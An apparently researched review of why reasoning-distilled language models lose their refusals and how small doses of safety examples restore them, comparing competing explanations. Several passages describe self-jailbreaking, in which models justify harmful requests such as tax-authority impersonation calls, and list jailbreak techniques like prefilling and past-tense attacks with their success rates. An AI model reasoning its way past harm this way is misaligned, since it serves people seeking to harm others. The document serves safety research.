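# How much safety data a reasoning-distilled model needs, and what the answer shows about why safety is lost

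## Reasoning distillation, the loss of safety, and what a dose-response test can show

Reasoning distillation trains a language model on worked solutions written by a stronger model, to make it better at multi-step problems. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. Each solution consists of a reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text the teacher writes first, and a final answer. The student is usually a chat model that already follows instructions and refuses to help with crimes, violence or abuse. After distillation on mathematics, science or code, it solves harder problems, but it also often answers harmful requests that it used to refuse, even though its new training data do not deal with such requests.

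Developers can restore refusals by training the student on safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a safe response. The number of examples needed affects the cost and is also a clue to what distillation did to the student. Retraining should take long if the student has lost its knowledge of which requests are harmful, but a few examples may be enough if it still has that knowledge and has stopped acting on it. Several research groups have therefore varied the amount of safety data and measured the resulting refusals, much as a pharmacologist varies a dose and records the response.

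### How a student learns from a teacher's traces

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the smallest and best-documented distillation recipes. The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write a trace and a solution for each. They dropped badly formatted items and questions that an ordinary chat model could already solve, then sampled across subjects, favoring long traces. This left 1,000 examples containing about 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

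During training the student receives a question and learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(traceᵢ, answerᵢ | questionᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples and p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's text. The loss is not computed on the questions, and special markers separate the trace from the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on the 1,000 examples for five epochs in batches of 16. Training took 315 weight updates and 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors. The student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, improved from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Only about 54% of the teacher's solutions were correct, but the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

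A week later the same group regenerated the traces with DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, and used the same procedure to train a better student, s1.1. A smaller version, s1.1-7B, starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. Several of the safety experiments use s1.1-7B, which has public data and is cheap to train.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already refused harmful requests before reasoning distillation. Its developers had trained it in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses; a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores responses. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists harmlessness among the criteria for labeling the scoring model's training data, but does not establish which stage contributed most to refusal. Google DeepMind's interpretability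 team found that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the production models on safety tests, though the team warned against extending this finding to other model families. If Qwen is similar, it learned to refuse largely by imitating examples, and distillation continues the same kind of training with different examples.

### How researchers measure the result

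The usual measure of harmful compliance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Many of the tests discussed here state the harmful request plainly, without a jailbreak.

StrongReject is the benchmark that recurs most often. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because older test sets contained duplicates, unanswerable questions and requests that models will grant anyway. It has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. A grading model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

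score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. One that agrees to help but contains nothing usable scores zero. Scoring the content guards against overrating harm, as a grader that only searched for refusal phrases did. It rated harm 0.48 higher than human labelers did on the same scale.

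Later studies often keep the prompts and change the grader. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, have a model rate only the final answer, not the trace, from 1 to 5, and use a threshold of 2 to decide which answers count as successful attacks. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, use a safety classifier with manual checks and report the share of safe responses, so higher is better. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

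Over-refusal is the opposite failure, the refusal of harmless requests. The standard test is XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits to the safe ones, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. Both halves are necessary because a model that complies with everything gets a perfect score on the safe half. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. In tests by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B refused none of the safe prompts, but it also answers most harmful requests.

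Reasoning accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems with known solutions. The common test sets are GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points). Researchers call the accuracy lost to safety training a safety tax. The limit on response length also affects scores. Xie and colleagues allow 5,000 tokens for trace and answer together, while the traces of a 32-billion-parameter s1 model averaged nearly 7,000 tokens on AIME.

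### The size of the loss in one model

Xie and colleagues ran the student before and after distillation through the same tests. The numbers in the table are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, JBB-Behaviors (100 requests) | 97.0 | 28.0 |
| Safe responses, StrongReject (313 requests) | 94.6 | 38.0 |
| Safe responses, WildJailbreak (250 requests) | 56.8 | 48.8 |
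| **Average safety score** | **82.8** | **38.3** |
| Harmful responses, BeaverTails (1,000 requests) | 18.6 | 55.1 |
| Average reasoning accuracy, four benchmarks | 40.2 | 57.8 |

The loss varied widely across benchmarks. The safety score fell by 69 points on JBB-Behaviors and 57 on StrongReject, but by only 8 on WildJailbreak, where the original student was already weak. Distillation mostly removed the student's ability to refuse the kinds of harmful requests it had handled well. Yong and Bach found the same pattern with a different grader. Chat models with attack success rates below 5% on StrongReject had reasoning versions with rates between 60% and 95%.

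The gain in reasoning is less certain than the loss of safety. Most of the gain comes from MATH500, where accuracy rose from 19.2% to 81.4%. The 19.2% is suspiciously low, since Muennighoff and colleagues measured 84.0% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Part of the gap might be due to a scoring method that missed correct answers in the chat model's format. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 28.7%.

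Not every student loses this much safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation from DeepSeek R1 generally weakened safety, but that the effect was small or absent in some students. The size of the loss also depends on the measure used. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from and scored the toxicity of their output under a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's own distilled models averaged 20%, close to the 18% of the chat models. A group of models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, which includes s1.1, averaged 42%.

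### What counts as a dose

A safety example can be as short as a harmful request and a one-line refusal, or it can include a reasoning trace. *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 examples, sorts harmful requests into eight categories and writes a policy for each category based on AI companies' published rules. A model then writes a trace that applies the policy to the request, followed by a safe answer.

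The dose is the amount of safety data a student receives. Researchers state it in at least three units: the number of different examples, their share of the training mixture, and the number of presentations, which is how many times the student trains on a safety example, counting repeats. Three experiments from later sections show how much these measures differ.

| Experiment | Examples | Share of mixture | Presentations |
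|---|---|---|---|
| 50 safety examples mixed with 1,000 reasoning examples, five epochs | 50 | 4.8% | 250 |
| 10 safety examples alone, after distillation, five epochs | 10 | 100% | 50 |
| 500 replay examples (old behavior, repeated) beside 5,000 examples of a new task | 500 | 9.1% | 500 per epoch |

The shares are 50/1,050 and 500/5,500, and the ten examples, each shown five times, make 50 presentations. The ten-example run has the smallest dose of the three by number of examples but the largest by share, because the student trains on nothing else in that run. "Ten examples are enough" therefore cannot be compared directly with "5% is enough". The percentage can also mislead, because Yong and Bach describe their 50 examples as 5% of STAR-1, the safety dataset, and this is close to their share of the mixture only by coincidence.

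When safety examples make up 4.8% of the data, a random batch of 16 contains 0.76 of them on average, and nearly half of the updates include none. Their share of the tokens may be even smaller. The original 1,000 reasoning examples average 4,700 tokens each, so if the 50 safety examples averaged 500 tokens, they would make up about 0.5% of the text.

The best way to measure the dose of safety data depends on what the student lacks. If it has to relearn which requests are harmful, the number of different examples should matter most, since a repeat contains no new information. If it only needs to be prompted toward behavior it has already learned, a few examples shown many times might work as well as many shown once. If the reasoning data make it more compliant and the safety data make it less so, the share of safety data in the training mix should matter most. An experimenter can separate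 these possibilities by holding one measure fixed while varying another. For example, ten examples over 25 epochs and 50 examples over five epochs both make 250 presentations, so a difference in results would suggest that variety matters.

### Five explanations for the loss

**Erasure** is the explanation that distillation overwrites what the student had learned about refusing. As in the usual picture of catastrophic forgetting, new training changes the weights that an older behavior relied on. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested a version of this explanation on ordinary fine-tuning with harmless data. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original model, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned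 versions of eight chat models.

Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 models, by the researchers' criterion of a 10-point rise in harmful compliance. Yet at the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every one, including a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer, where the probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation in models with weakened refusal, against 87% in the others. This is evidence against the idea that training erases the distinction between harmful and harmless, at least when the training is short and uses ordinary answers. It does not show that the same holds after training on long traces, and a probe can find information that the model does not use.

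**Suppression** is the explanation that the student still has its safety knowledge but no longer acts on it. Yong and Bach asked several reasoning models, including s1.1, to classify the StrongReject prompts as safe or unsafe. The models were right 95% to 99% of the time, even though they answer most of these prompts when asked directly. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that the internal signs of refusal hold during early reasoning and drop sharply at the last tokens of the trace, just before the answer.

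**Missing rehearsal** is the explanation that refusal drifts because nothing in the distillation data exercises it. The natural remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old behavior into the new training. Results from Cao and colleagues complicate this explanation. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusal in all seven of the main chat models, while fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, weakened it in only one. Neither dataset is meant to rehearse refusal, so something in the new data must matter as well as the absence of the old.

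**Increased compliance** is the explanation that reasoning training makes the student more likely to carry out any request, including one it recognizes as harmful. Yong and Bach favor this explanation. They found a direction in Qwen's activations that separates complying from refusing, and measured each model's position along it after the model read a harmful prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was far on the refusing side and s1.1-7B far on the complying side. The reasoning traces show how a model comes to comply. When asked for ways to steal credit card data, it notes the problem, assumes that the user is a security professional, and proceeds. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurs in between 20% and 60% of successful attacks, depending on the model, so it does not explain many of them.

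**Format shift** is the explanation that refusals were tied to the old answer format and do not carry over to answers that begin with a trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that a chat model has to decide whether to refuse before its first word, whereas a reasoning model writes a trace first. They found that in distilled models, small differences in the trace's opening sentence can fully determine whether the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the model's state at the first token of the trace already predicts the outcome well. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that refusal holds until the end of the trace and then collapses, though the two findings may describe different models or signals.

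Evidence from ordinary distillation, without reasoning traces, also suggests that format matters. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same harmless data with and without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, then tested all of them in chat format. For a small Gemma model, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose by 35 points after training in chat format and by 3 points after training on plain text. For a small Qwen model on another benchmark, it rose by 13 points and 0.1 points. The students trained on plain text also gained less in usefulness, so part of the protection may be that less of the new training carried over to the chat format.

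No paper sets out what all five explanations imply for the dose, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the definitions, not findings.

| Explanation | Dose needed | Kind of example needed | Recovery on harms the examples do not cover | Over-refusal | Reasoning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Large | Varied requests from every area of harm | Little | High at small doses | High |
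| Suppression | Small | Almost any clear refusal | Broad | Near the original level | Low |
| Missing rehearsal | Small, but spread through distillation | The student's old refusals | Broad if refusals share a common mechanism | Near the original level if harmless lookalikes are included | Low |
| Increased compliance | Grows with the amount of reasoning data | Requests recognized as harmful, then refused | Broad | Rises with the dose | Low to moderate |
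| Format shift | Small | Refusals that follow a reasoning trace | Broad | Near the original level | Low, unless the examples teach the student to skip its trace |

The erasure explanation predicts over-refusal at small doses because a student that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones can only learn to refuse both. The increased-compliance explanation predicts over-refusal at large doses because safety examples would work by making the student less willing to comply in general. Only the missing-rehearsal explanation makes timing central. If it is right, the same examples should improve safety more during distillation, when they can prevent the drift, than in a second training run afterward.

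More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Erasure and suppression are competing accounts of what remains in the student after distillation, while the other three describe how safety is lost. Increased compliance or a change of format could each cause suppression, and a lack of rehearsal could cause either suppression or erasure. Different students may also lose safety for different reasons.

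A small effective dose would therefore be evidence against erasure, but it would not show which of the other explanations is correct. Refusing might simply be easy to teach, so the result would refute erasure only if a student that had never had safety training needed a much larger dose. More informative tests would vary something besides the amount of safety data. They could include or omit reasoning traces in the safety examples, add the examples during or after distillation, or increase the reasoning data to see whether the dose has to grow too.

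## Safety examples mixed into the distillation run

The simplest way to preserve refusal during distillation is to add safety examples to the reasoning data. Yong and Bach tried this with s1.1-7B, using four amounts of safety data, and also measured how distillation had changed the student internally. Their experiment is the most direct test of how much safety data a student needs, although the distillation run was very small.

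### Retraining s1.1 with added safety examples

Yong and Bach drew random subsets of 50, 100, 250 and 500 examples from the STAR-1 safety set and added each one to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B. The subsets made up 4.8%, 9.1%, 20% and 33% of the resulting mixtures. The researchers changed only the markers around each safety trace, to match those in the reasoning data. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mixture, using the original s1 settings. Training on the smallest mixture therefore took about 330 weight updates instead of 315.

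They tested the students on two sets of harmful requests, StrongReject and SORRY-Bench, and measured reasoning on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. With 50 safety examples, the attack success rate on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9% (about 15 of the 313 requests), close to the level of the chat models before distillation. Yong and Bach report refusal rates above 95% on their safety benchmarks and no loss of reasoning ability.

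The paper graphs the results for all four doses but gives exact values only for the smallest, 50 examples. That dose already reduced the rate on StrongReject to 4.9%, so larger doses could lower it by at most another 4.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore came with the first 50 examples. The experiment cannot show where the benefit begins, because no run used between 1 and 49 examples.

Yong and Bach tested only the Qwen student in the first version of their paper, from October 2025. The final version, for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, adds several jailbreaks and a second student, Llama-3-8B trained on the s1 data. The adaptive attack uses a prompt tuned to get past refusals, the past-tense attack is a question about how people used to do something harmful, and the prefilling attack supplies the first words of a compliant response. WildJailbreak is a collection of prompts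 that use thousands of jailbreak tactics. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Test | s1.1-7B | s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples | Distilled Llama-3-8B | Distilled Llama-3-8B with 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, plain requests | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| StrongReject, adaptive attack | 85.4 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 16.7 |
| StrongReject, past-tense attack | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
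| StrongReject, prefilling attack | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The safety examples contain only plain requests, so they did not train the students to resist jailbreaks. Even so, the success rate of every attack fell by about 70 points or more. Preventing the remaining failures seems to require a different kind of data rather than more data. A Llama model trained on all of STAR-1 had attack success rates of 7.8% on StrongReject and 21.4% on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.1% and 24.6% for the model trained with 50 examples. The difference on StrongReject is one request. A similar model trained with RECAP, a method that teaches recovery from flawed reasoning, had rates of 0.3% and 11.3%. These comparisons are rough, because the paper does not state whether the other models had the same reasoning data or received their safety training at the same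 stage.

### How a distilled student comes to help

In self-jailbreaking, a model reasons its way into answering a harmful request. In one example, a user wants to automate calls with a recorded message that impersonates the American tax authority. The model writes that this could be a felony, speculates that the user might live in a country with different laws, and then gives instructions. In other traces, the model treats the request as hypothetical, fictional or educational, or suggests that answering could do some good. When the researchers sorted 100 such traces from five models, assumed good intentions, hypothetical situations and positive outcomes were among the most common excuses.

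They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find these passages and checked it against 250 traces they labeled by hand. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of all the traces that did.

The student does not seem to copy its excuses from the teacher. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for phrases that recur in the excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and did not find them. Self-jailbreaking also appears in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's traces. Reasoning training may teach a model to keep trying interpretations of a problem until one leads to an answer. Given a harmful request, the model would then find an interpretation under which helping seems acceptable.

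The researchers give two main reasons for thinking that the distilled models still recognize harmful requests. First, the models labeled nearly all of the StrongReject prompts unsafe in the classification test, but all of these prompts are harmful, so a model that labeled everything unsafe would score 100%. Second, more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces correctly describe the request as harmful or illegal. This is partly true by definition, because the instructions to GPT-5 require that the model understand the harm before it makes excuses. The traces still show that recognition and compliance often occur together. *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, by Mao, Zhang and colleagues, describes the same pattern, in which reasoning models recognize harmful intent and then override that judgment.

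### Measuring compliance and perceived harmfulness

Besides the compliance direction, Yong and Bach looked for a direction that represents the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. Both are directions in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

The researchers found the compliance direction by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer safety-related questions from XSTest under two system prompts, one instructing it always to help and the other always to decline. They discarded answers that did not follow the instruction, averaged the activations for the rest, and subtracted the refusing average from the complying one. They found the direction for perceived harmfulness the same way, except that they asked the model to classify each prompt and instructed it to call everything harmful or everything harmless. They took both directions from the original Qwen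 model because it follows such instructions better than s1.1-7B does.

The projection score measures how far the student's state points in one of these directions:

score at layer l = ⟨hₗ, vₗ⟩ / ‖V‖

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, vₗ is the direction at that layer, and the angle brackets are their dot product, which grows as they line up. V joins the direction vectors of all layers into one long vector, and dividing by its length puts the layers on a common scale. A higher score on the compliance direction means the student's state is more like that of a model about to help.

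The two directions are nearly independent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and they have different effects. When the researchers asked the model to classify a harmful request, pushing it away from compliance made it decline the task, while pushing it away from perceived harmfulness made it label the request safe. A model can therefore become more compliant without becoming worse at recognizing harm.

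The difference in compliance between s1.1-7B and the original Qwen model arose mostly in the later layers. It was already present at the end of the request, so the reasoning training had made s1.1-7B more likely to comply even before it wrote any justification for complying.

The excuses then add to the effect. Yong and Bach took 102 hand-labeled cases of self-jailbreaking and stopped each trace at the sentence containing the excuse. They had the student rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, and left everything before it unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The rewritten ones barely changed either score (−0.2 and +0.1). All six kinds of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. Assuming good intentions lowered perceived harmfulness most, by 4.1, and speculating about the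 law lowered it least, by 1.9.

The researchers also tested whether they could reverse the process by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

hₗ ← hₗ + α · vₗ

They steered at every layer, starting right after an excuse, with α between 0.1 and 0.35 for perceived harmfulness. Without steering, about 90% of the responses scored 3 out of 5 for harm, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. Refusals became more common as α increased. In one case, the student's reasoning had already justified explaining how to build a white supremacist website, but after steering it refused and cited the legal and ethical consequences. Steering away from compliance also produced more refusals.

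The steering result is the study's best evidence that distillation did not erase refusal. The researchers changed one internal signal without retraining, and the student again refused and gave relevant reasons, so the connection between detecting harm and refusing must still have been there. However, strong enough steering could also make a model refuse anything, and the paper does not report how the same steering affects harmless requests.

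Measured perceived harmfulness also depends on how the researchers compute the direction. The StrongReject prompts register as safe when they use activations from the model's answers, but as clearly unsafe when they use activations from the prompts. Perceived harmfulness drops after an excuse with both methods, so that finding is more secure than any claim about how harmful the request seemed at the start.

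### What the added examples changed

After training on 50 safety examples, the student still made excuses, and about 37% of its safe responses had self-jailbreaking in the trace. But its compliance score fell, and it usually refused despite the excuses. In one trace, it considers discussing a computer virus in a historical context and imagines that the user might be curious, then recalls that the policies prohibit helping with malware and refuses. Some of the 37% may be ordinary deliberation like this, where the student considers a harmless interpretation and rejects it. There is no matching figure for the student without safety data, because the earlier estimate of 20% to 60% covers only successful attacks.

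Increased compliance explains these results better than lost safety knowledge does. Fifty examples across the eight STAR-1 categories is about six per category, far too few to reteach a student which requests are harmful. Yet the student refused about 95% of the StrongReject requests and most of the jailbreaks. If distillation had instead made the student too willing to help, a small amount of training in the opposite direction could restore refusal across many kinds of harm. The compliance score should then also fall, and it did.

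The researchers defined the compliance direction by comparing answers with refusals, so almost any training that makes a student refuse more would move it toward the refusing side. The lower score confirms that the student's state changed, but doesn't show what caused the change.

Other explanations would also predict success with 50 examples. Under the format-shift explanation, the STAR-1 examples could have worked because their reasoning traces taught the student to refuse in its new format. Under the missing-rehearsal explanation, they could have worked because the student saw them throughout distillation. Yong and Bach did not test the same 50 examples without traces, or after distillation instead of during it. In the trace about the computer virus, the student appeals to policies much as the reasoning in STAR-1 does, so it may have learned a new way to refuse instead of recovering its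 old one.

Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers prevented them from writing a trace. They argue that this prevents self-jailbreaking, but it also returns the model to roughly its old answer format, so format shift predicts the same result. The size of the effect also varies between models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched the reasoning trace on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. The biggest increase was 9.1 points, far less than the loss in s1.1-7B. Qwen3's developers trained it to work with or without a trace, so the trace may reduce safety more in a student that has just learned to write one.

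### Limits of the experiment

Only one student, with 7 billion parameters, received all four doses, and the Llama student received only the smallest. The distillation set was also tiny, and a run of about 315 updates may leave most of a student's earlier training in place, while training on hundreds of thousands of traces could change the student more. The result is therefore good evidence about light distillation but weaker evidence about large-scale distillation.

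In the safety tests, the researchers limited the trace to 500 tokens. File names in the study's code repository, BatsResearch's *Self-Jailbreaking of Reasoning Language Models*, indicate that they also limited the answer to 200 tokens. The mathematics and science tests allowed traces of up to 8,000 tokens. A longer trace gives the student more room both to justify a harmful answer and to reconsider it, so it could make the student either less safe or safer. The limit on answers probably matters less, because even a mostly unhelpful answer counted as a successful attack if it contained one useful detail.

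The paper reports one result for each dose, with no repeated runs using different random seeds or subsets of STAR-1. This matters most for the smallest dose, because another random 50 examples could cover some categories poorly. The reasoning tests are also too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Still, the absence of a reported loss here is notable, because Xie and colleagues found a clear one when they trained s1.1-7B on safety data after distillation.

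The biggest omission is over-refusal. Yong and Bach used XSTest questions to find their two directions but do not report how often the retrained student refuses harmless requests. The STAR-1 examples they added pair harmful requests with refusals, so the student could have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Neither StrongReject, which has no harmless requests, nor a mathematics test would reveal this.

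### Whether the dose is a count or a share

Yong and Bach always used 1,000 reasoning examples, so the number of safety examples and their share of the mixture rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The distinction matters much more in a larger run. If format shift causes the safety loss, 50 examples might be enough at any scale, but if compliance grows with every reasoning example, the share of safety examples has to stay roughly constant.

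The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of its open model Olmo 3 Think on about 2.2 million examples, not counting safety data. Keeping safety examples at 4.8% of a run that size would require about 109,000 of them. With 50, only about one in every 44,000 examples would be a safety example.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports using 89,642 prompts from three safety datasets. Nvidia used far fewer to train two of its open reasoning models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2,000 safety samples, including some harmless prompts, alongside 3.9 million samples for science, conversation and tool use. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety samples, alongside about 791,000 for following instructions and 822,000 for using tools in conversation. Both Nvidia mixtures also contain other data, so their safety shares in the table are upper limits.

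| Training mixture | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, smallest dose (Yong and Bach) | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (*Olmo 3*) | 89,642 | 2,178,826 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (*Olmo 3*) | 86,224 | 2,167,692 | 3.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 2 (*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*) | 2,000 | At least 3.9 million | About 0.05% or less |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*) | 4,000 | At least 1.6 million | About 0.25% or less |

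Developers have not settled on a common share of safety data. Their recipes can't establish which share is enough, because they record what the developers chose and not what would have happened with less. The examples also differ in kind. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes giving each safety example a short trace about why the request may be unsafe, while *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes wrapping unsafe prompts in safety instructions and filtering the responses with a classifier.

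Independent tests of Olmo 3 suggest that a model can be fairly safe when safety examples make up about 4% of its fine-tuning data. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model at several stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, and fine-tuning on the mixture with reasoning traces reduced this to 8.9%. A sibling model fine-tuned on ordinary answers reached 3.0%, but its training data also differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of reasoning. Olmo 3 also started from a base model instead of a chat model that already refused unsafe requests, so its safety data had to teach refusal as well as preserve it.

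*Olmo 3* also compares the fine-tuned model with other reasoning models on a combined safety score, where higher is better. At 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 scored 65.8 after fine-tuning and OpenThinker3 scored 31.6. Yong and Bach list OpenThoughts, the project behind OpenThinker3, among those that trained only for capability. About 41% of the Olmo 3 mixture uses prompts from the same project, which makes this comparison more informative than most, although the two models differ in other ways. Olmo 3 has a smaller lead over DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.0, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 63.6, almost the same as the larger Olmo 3 model's 64.8. Preference training and reinforcement learning added further safety training and raised the smaller Olmo 3 model's score from 65.8 to 70.7.

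*GR-SAP* (2026) mixed safety data into ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, at ratios from 0 to 0.3. A ratio of 0.1 was enough to preserve safety in both of the chat models tested. In OLMo 2, harmful responses to WildJailbreak fell from 2.94% to 1.67% with GSM8K and from 3.02% to 1.38% with MATH. Adding more safety data then made safety worse, and Llama 3's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.86% to 8.07% with GSM8K as the ratio approached 0.3. The paper suggests that a large volume of added data can itself shift the model's behavior. Yong and Bach report no such increase, although safety data made up as much as a third of their mixture. The models in *GR-SAP* had lost little safety before the safety data was added, so the ratio of 0.1 may not apply to a student that answers 80% of harmful requests.

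The composition of the remaining data can matter too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese-language model whose set of harmful requests was expanded from 50 to 465 while the amount of general data stayed the same. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The number of refusal examples and their share both rose, so this result does not separate the two effects either, but it shows that a number of examples that seems safe can be too many for the rest of the mixture.

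The amount of safety data needed may also depend on the student's training before distillation. For the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft researchers ran the same kind of reasoning training on the finished Phi-4 chat model and on an earlier checkpoint without its final training. The two did about equally well on reasoning, but the one that started as a chat model was slightly safer, which the researchers attributed to its earlier safety training. If distillation had completely erased the effects of that training, the starting point should have made no difference. But the advantage was small, so the effects may have survived only in part, or the two versions may have differed little in safety before distillation.

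## Safety examples given after distillation

Repair is a second training run on safety examples after distillation. It tests how easily a student starts refusing harmful requests again, while mixing safety examples into distillation tests how much data the student needs to keep refusing them. A quick recovery does not show whether the student would have lost refusal under a different distillation recipe.

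Repair usually trains the student on safety data alone, so no reasoning examples push it back toward complying with harmful requests or help it keep its new skills. Repair is the only option for someone who downloads a finished reasoning model and cannot rerun its distillation.

Many repair experiments use models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and some of these never had much safety to lose. DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version (R1-7B) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version (R1-8B) from base models, not from chat models that already refused harmful requests. Repairing these models may therefore partly mean giving them their first safety training. The s1.1 models started from a chat model, so they are better suited to studying lost refusals.

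### From 40,000 examples to 1,000

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an early safety dataset with long reasoning traces. They drew 50,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak training data, with equal numbers of plain harmful, plain harmless, jailbreak-style harmful and jailbreak-style harmless prompts. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model answered each prompt five times. The researchers kept a prompt only if Meta's Llama Guard classifier rated all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random. The final dataset has 40,000 examples, 17,888 of which contain harmful requests.

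Two epochs of training on SafeChain modestly raised the share of safe responses to StrongReject requests, from 36.4% to 53.4% for R1-7B and from 46.6% to 62.3% for R1-8B. When the researchers trained both models on the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that writes no reasoning trace, the shares reached 95.2% and 98.1%, although the models lost some reasoning ability. SafeChain's gain was therefore small because of its responses, not because of the choice or number of prompts.

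Later tests confirmed that the number of SafeChain examples matters little. *STAR-1* trained R1-7B on either a random 1,000 of them or all 40,000. The average safety score rose from 45.4% before this training to 67.1% with the smaller set and 70.6% with the larger one, so using 40 times as much data added 3.5 points.

STAR-1 had a much larger effect with only 1,000 examples. It started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, and removing duplicates left 40,961. DeepSeek R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each one, and GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and quality of reasoning. 2,368 examples received full marks on all three. STAR-1 then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

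STAR-1 trained five of DeepSeek's distilled models on these examples for five epochs in batches of 128, or about 40 weight updates. Before training, the models' average safety scores ranged from 35.8% for the smallest to 68.4% for the largest. Afterward they ranged from 90.3% to 96.1%. Every retrained model was safer than the ordinary chat model of the same family and size, mainly because it did better on WildJailbreak and on harmful requests from real conversations. The examples must therefore have taught some caution that even the chat models lacked.

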